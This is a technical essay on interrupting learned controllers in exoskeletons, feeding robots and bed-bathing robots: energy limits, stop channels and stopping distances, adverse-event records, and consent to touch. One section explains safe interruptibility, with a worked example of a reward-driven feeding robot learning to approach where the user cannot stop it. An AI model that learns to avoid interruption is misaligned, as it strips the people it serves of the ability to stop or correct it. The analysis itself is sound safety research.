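Zero assistance always counts as matched, so an exoskeleton that did nothing would score 100%. That makes sense for a healthy arm, but if the wearer needs the motors to stay upright, the moment when the exoskeleton dropped them would also count as a success.

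### Limiting the energy

A passive controller can never give the wearer more energy than it had stored at the start plus what the wearer has since put in. This rules out the growing oscillations that can occur when a person and a motor keep reacting to each other.

Lifting somebody's arm takes energy, so a passive exoskeleton needs a budget. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, keep track of it with an energy tank, which is a running total in software. Assisting a movement drains the tank, and the wearer refills it by pushing the exoskeleton along. When the energy *H* approaches a lower limit *L*, the controller multiplies the part of its command that delivers assistance by

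$$\alpha=\tfrac12\left[1-\cos\!\left(\pi\,\frac{H-L}{\delta}\right)\right]$$

where δ is the width of the band over which the assistance fades. Halfway down the band, half the assistance remains. With a quarter of the band left, 15% remains, and at the limit there is none. The exoskeleton then compensates only for its own weight and friction, so it follows the arm without helping it.

The torques come from a policy trained to move a simulated arm with 24 muscles and tendons. Its raw output contains sharp spikes, so a further step smooths it and limits the torque and its rate of change. This step also uses an anomaly score learned from healthy people moving normally in the exoskeleton. An anomaly can lower or raise the torque. When a wearer suddenly reversed direction to imitate a collision, the score rose and the torque fell. Near a shoulder position where the software can't reliably convert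 between the arm's joints and the exoskeleton's, the torque rose to steer the arm away.

In tests with five able-bodied people, muscle activity fell by up to 48% in a multi-joint movement. Chen and colleagues prove that their controller is passive if the error in its friction model stays within a known bound. Their proof that it also delivers the intended torque assumes that whatever the exoskeleton touches absorbs energy, but a person's muscles can also add energy, and a spasm can do so suddenly.

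Passivity also doesn't limit the torque on a joint that isn't moving. Power is torque times speed, so an exoskeleton pressing an elbow against the end of its range delivers no energy, however hard it pushes. The exoskeleton in these tests can produce more than 48 newton-metres, so torque and angle limits are still necessary.

The energy tank is harder to size for a device that carries its wearer. A wrong torque of 12 newton-metres that turns a hip by 5 degrees delivers only about 1 joule, while helping a 70 kg person out of a chair takes roughly 275 joules if their centre of mass rises by 40 cm. A tank large enough for that would allow many harmful pushes, but a smaller one could run out when the person is halfway up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their controller guarantees no minimum assistance. Cutting power when the tank is empty is reasonable for an arm, but a leg exoskeleton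 would also need a way to lock its joints or lower the wearer.

### When the muscles push back

Spasticity makes stopping harder. It is common after a stroke or spinal cord injury, and causes muscles to tighten when stretched, especially if the stretch is fast. A controller that pushes harder when a leg falls behind can therefore provoke more resistance. *Adaptive Torque Control of Exoskeletons under Spasticity Conditions via Reinforcement Learning* (Chavarrías, Rodriguez-Cianca and Lanillos, 2025) reports that current recommendations exclude people above grade 1+ on a clinical scale of spasticity that goes up to 4.

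Researchers trained a policy to straighten a simulated knee from 90 degrees while keeping the torque on the joint low. They compared it with a PID controller, a standard design that pushes harder the further a joint is from its target and the longer it stays away from it. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the policy's peak torque under spastic conditions was on average 10.6% lower than the PID controller's. The policy used one network for every level of spasticity, whereas the PID controller was tuned for the mildest. Tuning the PID controller for each patient might have narrowed the gap.

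At the most severe level Chavarrías and colleagues simulated, the policy stopped 11.5 degrees short of the target, compared with 9.3 degrees for the PID controller. They interpret this as putting safety ahead of finishing the movement. That priority is sensible, but stopping short also means that some of the reduction in torque came from doing less of the task. They left out grade 4 because they considered any movement potentially harmful to patients at that grade.

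The study involved no patients or physical exoskeleton. The policy was trained to avoid high torque by a penalty that increased above 75 newton-metres, but the only firm cap was the motor's maximum of 100 newton-metres. *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter design that builds a "safe corridor" into the actions available to the policy.

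If the exoskeleton freezes during a spasm, it keeps the muscle stretched, but if it lets go, the leg may snap back. Yielding slowly in the direction of the spasm is probably the best response for a seated patient, but a standing patient might fall.

### Cutting or fading a mistimed torque

Suppose someone wearing the hip exoskeleton is swinging a leg forward when a child runs in front of them. The wearer wants to put the foot down, but the motor is still pushing the thigh forward with 10 newton-metres. This controller normally lags somewhat behind the wearer. In simulation, its forward push peaked 166 milliseconds after the wearer's own, and its backward push peaked 103 milliseconds after. A tenth of a second after the wearer changes their mind, about nine-tenths of the network's input still describes the old step.

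A monitor now orders the torque to zero. If that order passes through the exoskeleton's smoothing filter, which has a time constant of 0.15 seconds, the torque doesn't stop at once but decays as

$$\tau(t)=10\,e^{-t/0.15}$$

The table shows this decay alongside a case in which a knee motor is supplying 40 newton-metres to hold up a bent leg when the stop begins. An instant cut would bring both torques to zero within one control cycle, about 0.01 seconds.

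| Time after the stop order (s) | Unwanted hip torque left by a fade (N·m) | Knee support left by a fade (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 5.1 | 21 |
| 0.15 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 5 |

At the hip, fading the torque out is worse than cutting it instantly. If the wearer doesn't resist and the leg is 0.9 metres long with a moment of inertia of 2.5 kg·m² (a plausible value for an adult), the fading torque carries the foot about 9 cm further forward over 0.3 seconds than the wearer's own movement would. An instant cut reduces that to about 1 cm, and the wearer loses little because they could walk without the help anyway.

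At the knee, cutting the motor's torque instantly is worse than fading it out, because the wearer suddenly has to supply all 40 newton-metres and people usually need at least 0.15 seconds to respond deliberately. With a fade, the motor still supplies 15 newton-metres after 0.15 seconds, so the wearer's muscles can take over gradually. If the wearer's legs are paralysed, a fade only delays the fall by a fraction of a second, so the knee has to lock or lower them under power instead.

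An exoskeleton should immediately cut any torque that opposes the wearer and gradually fade out any that supports them. Telling the two apart is hard because a wrong estimate of what the wearer wants may have caused the problem. A pressure sensor under the foot could at least show whether the leg is bearing weight, without relying on the policy. For a light hip exoskeleton, cutting the torque every time is simpler and probably good enough. The cut has to come after the smoothing filter, which would otherwise turn it into a fade.

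### Injuries so far

The FDA's TPLC database, which collects regulatory records by device type, lists 17 adverse-event reports for powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. Six carry the label "bone fracture", two "limb fracture" and one "hip fracture", though a report can carry several labels. One lists an abrasion and another a bruise. One device was "unstable" and one "tipped over". In seven reports, nobody identified a problem with the device or its use. The database doesn't include the number of people who used exoskeletons, so these counts can't be converted to a rate.

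Many fractures happen without a fall. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (2024), a randomised trial, two participants had exoskeleton-related fractures when they first stood and stepped in the device. Both may already have had undiagnosed heel bone fractures. After the trial added foot X-rays to its screening, no more device-related fractures occurred. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* describes someone who broke both heel bones after a first training session, despite passing a thorough screening. In its *ReWalk Important Safety Information*, the manufacturer Lifeward reports limb fractures in less than 4% of users.

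Bones weaken after years without bearing weight, so an ordinary step can break one even when every torque is within its limit. A person without feeling in their legs may not notice the break, so a torque limit can't replace a bone scan or an X-ray before the first session.

Skin damage is more common and usually mild. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability of the ABLE lower-limb* exoskeleton (2023) recorded 81 adverse events in 242 sessions, mostly skin lesions and pain. The assessors attributed eight to the device, and nobody fell or broke a bone. A *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* of the same exoskeleton (2025) recorded 17 adverse events with it and 31 with passive leg braces, over 100 sessions each. Being strapped to a frame evidently carries risks even without a motor. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices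 in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) reports that such problems tend to appear when people first wear a device or train harder, so an update that increases assistance is a good reason to recheck the skin.

Published studies probably miss many adverse events. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and Font-Llagunes, 2021) covers 87 studies. Only 36 of them gave any information about adverse effects, and only one reported falls.

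None of these reports or reviews traces an injury to a learned controller. The closest case is in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* (2015), a review that attributes three falls by two people to "mechanical programming errors". An overhead tether caught them. Nothing in the review indicates that the exoskeleton used a learned controller.

This is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because few of the people in these records probably used one. For example, the National Library of Medicine's *DEVICE* record for ReWalk 7 classes the exoskeleton as "pre-programmed". The tests of learned control described above involved five healthy people each. Even if nobody is hurt in a test of that size, the risk of injury could still be as high as 45% per person, at 95% confidence.

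The FDA's problem categories don't distinguish learned controllers from hand-written ones. If a learned controller pushed the wearer's hip the wrong way and the wearer fell, the report might contain only "unstable" or "mechanical problem". To trace the fall to the controller, an investigator would need the exact version of the network that was running and a recording of the sensor readings and torques from the seconds before the fall.

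## How can the person being touched interrupt the robot?

Feeding arms are hard to interrupt because the people who need them usually can't push the fork away by hand and can't say "stop" with a full mouth. Designers tend to provide several controls, because each one fails for some people or at some point in the meal.

### Stop controls at the dinner table

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a University of Washington robot arm that feeds people, who operate it through a web app on their own phone or tablet. Users can pause the arm at any time, then send it back or steer it themselves. The researchers also mount a separate stop button within the user's reach, a standard accessibility switch that plugs into the system's laptop. The arm also stops moving toward the face if the fork meets more than 1 newton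 of force, about the weight of a 100-gram object.

Five people with motor impairments and a community researcher with quadriplegia, who had helped develop this arm, each ate a meal with it on campus. Afterward, the community researcher and four of the other five agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe. He then used the arm at home for ten meals over five days.

The trials also showed that a working control can be unavailable when someone needs it. One man operated his phone by voice, so he couldn't command the arm while he was chewing, which took about 30 seconds per bite, or while anyone was talking. The fork stayed at his mouth until he had finished and the conversation paused. The community researcher clicked his mouth joystick by sucking air through a straw, which could make him choke if he was chewing. Pop-up windows kept covering another user's app, and the researchers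 had to replace the stop button's worn adapter partway through the study. They also fixed a bug that made the arm return to a user's mouth immediately after the user had sent it back, if an automatic-continue setting was on.

The feeding system FEAST gives the user a stop button that takes little force to press and is held within reach by Velcro. In their safety notes, Jenamani and colleagues class this button as a protective stop and list the arm's built-in emergency stop as available only to the experimenter. The person being fed therefore couldn't use the built-in stop, which is probably more dependable because it doesn't need the researchers' own software.

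Both users had trouble with gesture controls during FEAST's six home meals. When one leaned forward to take a sip, the software misclassified the movement as a nod, the signal for "finished", and the arm withdrew too soon. That user switched to a button. The other user found that talking could look like the open-mouth signal for starting a transfer, so he created a new signal, holding his mouth open for five seconds. He also created one for the end of a face wipe, keeping his head still for five seconds. With the wiper at his mouth, he couldn't see on the screen which gesture the robot was waiting for, and he suggested letting users ask aloud, "what am I supposed to do right now?"

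Each of his two gesture detectors was right on 83% of the examples he had recorded. That may be good enough for a start signal, because the person can try again if the robot misses it. For a stop signal, an error rate of one in six would be far too high, and a five-second delay would be far too long.

### How far the fork travels

Between the wish to stop and the halt, the fork keeps moving while the person reacts, while the system processes the signal and while the arm brakes. If the fork's speed is *v* and the arm brakes at a constant rate *a*, the distance is

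$$d=v\,(t_{\text{person}}+t_{\text{system}})+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The Washington arm approached the mouth at up to 0.12 metres per second after the researchers sped it up from 0.10. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels only 0.7 cm while braking, so nearly all the stopping distance comes from the two delays.

The table compares the channels at that speed. The delay for head and throat movement includes the one-second window of sensor data used by WAFFLE, the learned bite-timing system. The other delays are plausible assumptions for a person who reacts in 0.3 seconds, and many users would take longer.

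| Channel | What the person must be able to do | Delay before braking (s) | Fork travel (cm) | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Press a switch without having to look for it | 0.4 | 5.5 | The switch has slipped out of reach or come unplugged |
| Pushing the arm | Reach the arm and push hard enough | 0.8 | 10.3 | The push is too weak, or no sensor registers it |
| One fixed spoken word | Speak clearly | 1.0 | 12.7 | The mouth is full, or the room is noisy |
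| Head or throat movement, read by a network | Move the head, chew or talk in a recognisable way | 1.3 | 16.3 | The network misreads an ordinary movement |
| Carer's remote stop | Get the carer's attention | 1.5 | 18.7 | The carer is looking elsewhere |
| Spoken sentence, read by a language model | Say a whole sentence clearly | 3.0 | 36.7 | The software mishears or misinterprets it |

In WAFFLE's tests with a small tabletop feeding robot, the fork started its approach about 38 cm from the mouth. At the speed assumed here, someone relying on a language model to interrupt the robot would have to object almost as soon as the fork started moving.

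Even the button is too slow for the last 5 cm, which the fork covers in 0.4 seconds. Slowing the fork to 3 cm per second there would cut the button's stopping distance to about 1.2 cm. It would add 1.25 seconds to a bite, a small delay in a system whose users typically took one to two and a half minutes per bite. One person whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed wanted the robot to move as fast as it could, "maybe up until those very last moments of moving towards my head". The Washington app already lets users set the speed near the mouth.

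The carer's delay in the table applies only if they are already watching. But feeding robots are partly meant to free carers for other things. During the Washington home trial, one carer did the laundry while the man ate, and watched the film during another meal. A remote stop is a useful backup, but it becomes less dependable the more the robot frees the carer to do other things.

Software can also monitor for problems. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes the PR2, a two-armed mobile robot whose software checks each feeding attempt for anomalies. Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia, used it at home for three days. The paper reports 70 attempts there without an anomaly, so these attempts can't show how well the software detects one.

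### Pushing the arm away

People who can reach the arm may find it most natural to push it away. Pistillo, Calinon and Caldwell, in *Bilateral Physical Interaction with a Robot Manipulator*, built this kind of stop into the learned motion itself. They guided an arm by hand to teach it to draw letters on a board. The software divided the demonstrated motion into small regions, each with its own rule for how the arm should move there. A weight determines how strongly each rule affects the arm. Along one direction, the weight at a distance *x* from the centre of a region is

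$$w(x)=e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where σ sets the width of the region. If σ is 5 cm, the command falls to 61% of its strength when someone pushes the arm 5 cm off course, 14% at 10 cm and 1% at 15 cm. Beyond that, only zero-gravity control remains, and the arm stays where the person leaves it. With the standard weights, which always add up to one, the arm would keep trying to move wherever the person put it.

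The person can stop the arm by pushing it well clear of the demonstrated path, without a button or software to recognise a command. However, someone with paralysed arms can't do this. Moving the arm back into the region around the path restarts it, so an accidental bump could restart it too. The method also works only if that region is limited. If designers add demonstrations until the arm can feed someone from any position, pushing it anywhere within reach will no longer stop it.

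A force sensor makes it easier to stop the robot by pushing, but only if the push reaches the sensor. The Washington arm stops at 1 newton near the face, but its sensor is on the fork, so it doesn't detect a push against the arm's elbow. Someone who can push only with their lips or cheek has to wait until the fork touches them, so the force cut-off protects them from hard contact but doesn't let them refuse contact beforehand.

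### Missed stops and false stops

Any detector that has to interpret movement will sometimes fail to stop the robot when the person wants it to stop (a missed stop) and sometimes stop it when they don't (a false stop). Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed stops but increases false ones.

WAFFLE stops the arm when the predicted time until the next bite exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold causes fewer false stops but more missed ones. Padmanabha and colleagues tried thresholds from 4 to 8 seconds. The network's predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average waiting time. Moments when people want the food and moments when they don't therefore often get similar predictions, so any threshold will cause some false or missed stops.

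In WAFFLE, the robot sometimes stopped by accident when people opened their mouths in anticipation of the fork, a clear sign that they accepted the bite. The network receives no camera images, and opening the jaw probably produces head movements and throat vibrations similar to those of chewing or talking, which both mean "wait".

Ignoring the network over the last 5 cm, as in the home trials, prevents these false stops. But the person then needs another control, such as FEAST's stop button, to stop the arm within that distance. A more cautious fix would be to slow the arm there and ignore only the signals typical of an opening mouth.

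A more sensitive detector misses fewer of the stops a person wants but halts the robot more often when they want it to continue. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person eats 90 meals a month, each with 30 approaches of the fork, and wants to stop two approaches per meal. A sensitive detector that misses 2% of the wanted stops and halts 20% of the other approaches would miss about 4 stops a month and cause 504 unwanted halts. A less sensitive detector that misses 20% and halts 2% would miss 36 stops and cause about 50 unwanted halts.

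| Setting | Missed stops per month | False stops per month |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | about 4 | about 500 |
| Relaxed | 36 | about 50 |

The number of false stops people will tolerate limits how sensitive a detector can usefully be. A false stop may delay the meal by only a few seconds, whereas if the detector misses a stop, the robot could push food at someone who is coughing. But the sensitive setting interrupts nearly six bites in every meal, so the user or a carer may turn the detector off after a few days, and it would then miss every stop.

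The right setting also depends on the person's other ways to refuse. When two people with motor impairments used WAFFLE at home, the man chose the most cautious setting and the woman chose the most assertive. He has little head movement and takes the fork inside his mouth, while she takes food from a fork that stops outside hers. Their choices may have been a matter of taste, but she could also decline a bite by not taking it, and he could not.

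Adding a second channel helps more than adjusting the first. If a button and a voice command each miss 10% of wanted stops, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. Their false stops roughly add up, so each channel should rarely trigger by accident. In practice, failures often coincide. A coughing fit disables both a voice command and a mouth joystick, and a spasm can affect both the hand and the head. The best second channel therefore uses a different part of the body that is unlikely to be affected at the same time. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) also recommends several forms of input, based on design sessions with six people with disabilities.

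With a hold-to-run control, the arm moves only while the person keeps pressing a switch. Six of the 14 people who supplied WAFFLE's training data used one. If the person faints, drops the switch or loses interest, the arm stops without a command. But holding a switch through every approach is tiring, and a spasm could keep it pressed.

### Why the stop should bypass the learned controller

A stop button should halt the arm without waiting for the learned controller to respond, because the controller may be the reason someone wants to stop. Suppose its policy mistakes the user's cheek for their mouth. If the button press is just another input to the policy, the response depends on training that has just failed. A stop that acts below the policy halts the arm whatever the policy outputs. The policy can still receive the signal so that it doesn't try to continue the old movement.

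The Washington system follows this principle with a separate safety program. Sixty times a second, the program checks that the force sensor and the stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm stops if it receives no "all clear" message for half a second, so it also stops if the safety program crashes or the button is unplugged. Nanavati and colleagues point out that keeping these checks in one place makes the critical code easier to verify.

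If pressing the button only ends the "all clear" messages, the fork can travel another 6 cm during the half-second limit before it starts to brake, which raises the button's total in the table from 5.5 to 11.5 cm. Connecting the button directly to the arm's own safety circuit would avoid this delay. It would also work if the laptop froze along with the program that counts the half second.

Speech can bypass the learned controller too, if a small recogniser listens for one fixed word and triggers the stop directly. The recogniser would also halt the arm when someone says "don't stop", but that mistake is usually harmless. A language model accepts freer wording but responds more slowly and less predictably. Kashyap and colleagues report that VoicePilot, a feeding robot that 11 older adults controlled by speaking to a language model, had delays and acted in unintended ways when commands were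 ambiguous.

FEAST's language model only changes settings, but one of its errors shows why it would be a poor way to stop the robot. During a meal, the system received the request "Top show continue confirmation pages on the web interface". The user had almost certainly said "stop", because his next request was not to show those pages. With the first letter missing, the model turned the confirmations on instead. The user whose request for a sip button had also changed the signal for forks needed five requests to get the settings right. Having to reword a request is a nuisance when changing a setting, but someone with a fork coming at their face has no time to try again.

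### Does a policy learn to avoid being stopped?

A stop that bypasses the policy can still affect it through training. Suppose a feeding robot keeps learning during use and receives a reward for every bite it delivers. Each stop prevents a reward, so the robot might learn to use approaches that people are less likely to stop, for example because they notice the fork too late.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong model an interruption as someone temporarily replacing the agent's choice of action with another. Roughly, they call a learning agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

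Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns from its next step. Two standard methods of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After an action earns a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*, they move the old value towards a target:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r+Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\max_b Q(s',b)$$

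(These versions leave out the usual discount for later rewards.) Sarsa uses *a′*, the action that came next, even if a person forced it. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, whether or not the robot took it.

Suppose a feeding robot can bring the fork from the front or the side. A bite from the front earns 10 points, and one from the side earns 8 because more food falls off. The user sees the fork coming from the front and stops half of those approaches midway, so the arm retracts and earns 0 points. They never notice the side approach in time to stop it.

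| Approach | Points if completed | Share stopped | Value under Sarsa | Value under Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Side | 8 | 0% | 8 | 8 |

Under Sarsa, the front approach is worth the average of 10 and 0, so the robot learns to approach from the side, where the user can't stop it. Under Q-learning, the front approach keeps its value of 10, because advancing was still the best action at the halfway point. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person forced.

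The result depends on how the software records a stop. In the example, it must record that the arm retracted. If it records "advance" followed by no bite, Q-learning counts the stop as a chance failure of advancing. Advancing from the front then averages 5 points under Q-learning too, and the robot switches to the side.

The proof for Q-learning also assumes a limited set of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. A neural network that works from camera images doesn't meet those conditions. Some early interruptions also have to fail, because otherwise the agent would never find out what happens if it carries on. The chance that an interruption takes effect can approach certainty only gradually. A real person's stop has to work the first time, so this is acceptable only with a simulated person.

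Safe interruptibility can also keep a feeding robot from learning what the user dislikes. Someone who stops half of all front approaches may dislike them, but the Q-learning robot in the example never learns this from the stops. A robot should learn from some interruptions. If it stops whenever it presses too hard, for instance, it should learn to press more gently. But it may instead learn to prevent the stop without removing the reason for it, and these two kinds of learning can be hard to tell apart. The community researcher in the Washington home trial wanted the fork to approach from below his line of sight, so a robot that learned to do this might be respecting his wishes while also making itself harder to stop. One precaution is to let learning adjust the timing or lower the speed, but to let only the user change the route.

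None of the feeding trials described here could have shown a robot learning to avoid interruption. WAFFLE's network stayed fixed during use, so it could not learn to prevent a stop, and FEAST's language model receives no reward for bites. The Washington system has a component that can learn during use, but it chooses how to pick up food, and the researchers switched its learning off for the campus meals. For robots that touch people, the effect is so far a theoretical prediction, and designers will need to test it once they start rewarding a policy for completed bites.

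## What counts as withdrawing consent, and can a robot recognise it?

A person can refuse a touch that would do them no harm. Suppose a robot is giving a woman a bed bath and wipes her stomach with a sponge at 3 newtons, far below any pain limit. She says, "Not there." No force limit has triggered, but the robot no longer has her permission. Conversely, someone with a stiff shoulder may want a robot to keep stretching it even though it hurts.

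An emergency stop halts the whole machine, and the robot can restart once the danger has passed. Withdrawing consent can be narrower, because the woman may not want her stomach touched but still want her arms washed. The robot can return to her stomach only if she agrees, even if its sensors show nothing wrong. She could press a stop button to refuse the touch, but the button doesn't indicate which contact she objects to, so the robot would have to stop all contact.

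### What a person agrees to

Consent to touch is a person's permission for a particular action on a particular part of their body, for a limited time and sometimes on conditions. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, give the example of a head waiter who approaches a guest and asks, "May I?" The guest holds out his arms and the waiter takes his coat. The guest's gesture wouldn't also permit the waiter to pat him down.

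The law on wrongs such as battery, which covers harmful contact, distinguishes actual, apparent and presumed consent. Actual consent is a willingness in the person's mind, and words and gestures are only evidence of it, so a robot can't measure it directly. Consent is merely apparent when someone reasonably but wrongly believes they have it, like a nurse who takes the blood pressure of a patient who secretly hates being touched. It is presumed when there is no time to ask but the person would surely agree, as when a bystander pushes a child out of the way of a car.

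Reluctant consent is the hardest kind for a robot to handle. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back memories of a trauma. A person may likewise lie still and silent through an unwanted wash, and a policy trained on recordings of baths could easily learn to treat that stillness as agreement.

Valid consent also requires that the person is able to decide and that nobody is pressuring them. They can revoke it at any time. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish refusal, which is final, from withholding consent for now, which allows the robot to ask again later.

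Work on care robots often uses "consent" to mean something other than permission to touch. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* summarises a 2025 British report that calls for clear rules on consent, meaning that users should understand what a robot can do, how it uses their data and when a human must oversee it.

### Consent at the start, during contact and through a guardian

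*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* treats informed consent as a precondition for using a care robot, to be given after people learn what the robot is for and what risks it poses. Asking once is practical because asking before every movement would be exhausting. One person who tried the WAFFLE feeding sensors told Padmanabha and colleagues that the sensors were preferable because they "did not require me to actively do anything".

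An agreement signed in March doesn't show whether someone wants their back washed on a particular morning in June. It is even weaker evidence if the robot keeps learning, because the person agreed to the robot's behaviour as it was in March. If an update makes the robot press harder or reach across the chest, the person should be asked again.

A second position is that consent must be renewed when the contact changes. Sarathy and colleagues compare this to two people sharing a library table, where one can move their books freely until the books cross the middle. During a bath, moving from the forearm to the upper arm may not require asking again, but moving to the armpit or chest does. Time can also be a boundary. In *A robotic shower system*, a study of acceptance, potential users wanted to choose when and for how long they showered. But if the boundaries are so fine that the robot asks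 too often, people may start saying yes without listening.

A robot can also let the person make the contact. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot accompanied 24 older adults on short walks. In the conditions with touch, the robot held out its arm, asked the person to take it and waited until they did. It asked them to let go before each turn. Anyone who didn't want the contact could avoid it by doing nothing. A bathing robot could similarly hold the sponge just above the skin and wait for the person to raise their arm to it, though many people who need a bed bath can't do that.

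People with advanced dementia can object even if they cannot give legally valid consent and a guardian or relative decides for them. In *Distributed agency in HRI*, a study in a care home for people with severe dementia, legal guardians consented to the research, but residents had close or physical contact with the robot only when they initiated it.

Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, explains that a guardian's permission isn't enough because competence varies with the task and from day to day. Someone who can't weigh up having surgery may still know that she doesn't want a shower. By default, he would accept her refusal. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, gives relatives a larger role because they know the person's earlier values and can voice them when the person no longer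 can. But past wishes can conflict with present ones, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which Nordgren quotes, holds that neither automatically takes precedence.

These positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Informed agreement at the start, from the person or a guardian, allows the robot to be used at all. Fresh agreement is needed when the contact changes in a way that matters to the person. During the bath, the person's own objection is enough to stop it, regardless of their legal capacity or who gave permission.

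### A specification for a bed bath

An engineer can write this as a rule. The robot may perform action *a* on body part *b* at time *t* only if

$$\text{allowed}(a,b,t)=P(a,b)\;\wedge\;K(t)\;\wedge\;(t<t_{\text{end}})\;\wedge\;\neg W(b,t)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". *P* is the list of permitted actions and body parts, *K* is true while the person's conditions hold, and *t*<sub>end</sub> is when the permission runs out. *W* becomes true when the person refuses contact with that body part, and stays true until they agree again. If *W* simply followed the signal, the sponge would return as soon as the woman stopped saying "no".

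Suppose she allows the robot to wash her arms, back and lower legs and to lift her arm by the wrist, but not to roll her over or touch her chest or groin. Her permission lasts 20 minutes, and she wants her daughter in the house throughout. Madan and colleagues' survey for PrioriTouch could help decide which body parts to ask her about first, though it can't replace her own answers. Respondents most often accepted help involving touch on the arms, hands and back, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals.

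| Event | What the robot does | What allows it to resume |
|---|---|---|
| She says "not there" | Lifts the sponge, marks that part as refused and asks whether to continue elsewhere | A clear yes, which covers only the parts named |
| She says "not yet" | Backs away and asks when to try again | Her yes at that later time |
| She pulls her arm away or stiffens | Releases the arm, backs away and asks what she wants | A clear yes |
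| She says "carry on" while pulling away | Treats this as a refusal and asks again once she is still | A yes without any sign of refusal |
| She stops responding | Lifts the sponge and calls her daughter | Her daughter checks on her, and she then agrees |
| Her daughter leaves the house | Stops washing and explains why | Her daughter returns, or she drops the condition, and she agrees |
| The 20 minutes run out | Stops washing | She agrees to a new time limit |

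When signals conflict, the robot obeys the refusal, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unwanted touch. It never takes silence as permission to resume washing, because someone who can't move can't physically block a sponge. FEAST does treat silence as permission for the next bite, but a person can refuse that bite by keeping their mouth closed.

The specification also needs to limit how often the robot may ask. A robot can repeat a request indefinitely, and a yes given to the tenth request in ten minutes is hardly voluntary. A reasonable rule would be for the robot to ask once and then leave the matter to a carer.

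Stopping a bath halfway through can leave the person wet, cold and covered in soap. In tests of *RABBIT* (2024), a bed-bathing robot, one participant's worst discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm. The safe state for a bath should include being rinsed, dried and covered. Drying also involves touch, so the robot could ask before the bath, "If you want to stop, may I dry you first?" If the person later refuses drying too, the robot should back away and call someone.

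### What has been tested

Spoken refusal is the easiest kind to interpret, but even systems that respond to speech may have no way to represent it. PrioriTouch converts each remark into a body part and one of four requests: much less force, slightly less, slightly more or much more. "Don't touch me there" fits none of them. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous remarks slow its learning.

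They also asked 11 people aged 21 to 28, none with mobility limitations, to compare describing their discomfort in words with requesting a change in force in newtons. Ten preferred words. A person played the part of the software, so the test didn't measure how accurately software would understand the participants.

*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) let people type messages to a chatbot while a robot pulled a sleeve up their left arm. If the sleeve snagged and the person chose to free it themselves, the robot resumed only after they confirmed that they had. This is a better restart rule than PrioriTouch's, which doesn't wait for the person's agreement. But when the person reported pain, the robot slowed down, and it ended the attempt only if the discomfort persisted at its minimum setting. A person who wanted the robot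 to stop could therefore find that it only slowed down.

The dressing robot also measured force, but classed anything up to 15 newtons as normal operation, so someone gently pulling their arm out of the sleeve with 10 newtons would not trigger a response. Rafiq and colleagues based these thresholds on what healthy participants found comfortable, not on whether someone was trying to leave.

HuggieBot 2.0, a hugging robot described in *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021), comes closest to recognising a physical withdrawal. It let go when the person took their hands off its back, which lowered the air pressure in its inflatable torso. It also let go when someone pushed against its arms hard enough to produce 20 newton-metres at a shoulder or elbow joint. In a study with 32 people, the robot gave more than 850 successful hugs. Seventeen participants said they preferred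 these releases to hugs that ended on a timer.

Those participants had volunteered for a study of hugging robots, and none refused a hug. A reluctant person would have a harder time getting away. Someone who never put their arms around the robot couldn't signal by letting go and would have to push. If they pushed 40 cm from the joint, they would need 50 newtons of force to reach 20 newton-metres, which may be too much for a frail person. Block and colleagues don't give a rate of missed or mistaken releases.

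No published study appears to have tested how well a robot distinguishes a flinch or tense muscles that mean "no" from a spasm, a reflex or a shiver. The contact classifier in *Feel the Bite* could identify imitated spasms, but its categories didn't include refusal.

For people with dementia, the best evidence comes from human observers. For *Nurturing Attentiveness*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024) filmed 14 people with advanced dementia while carers brushed their teeth, shaved them or helped with similar tasks. They looked for 13 kinds of refusal, including turning away, pushing, grabbing, crying and clenching the mouth, and found refusals in 32% of the five-minute sections of video. The most common form was pushing away in family homes and saying no in care homes.

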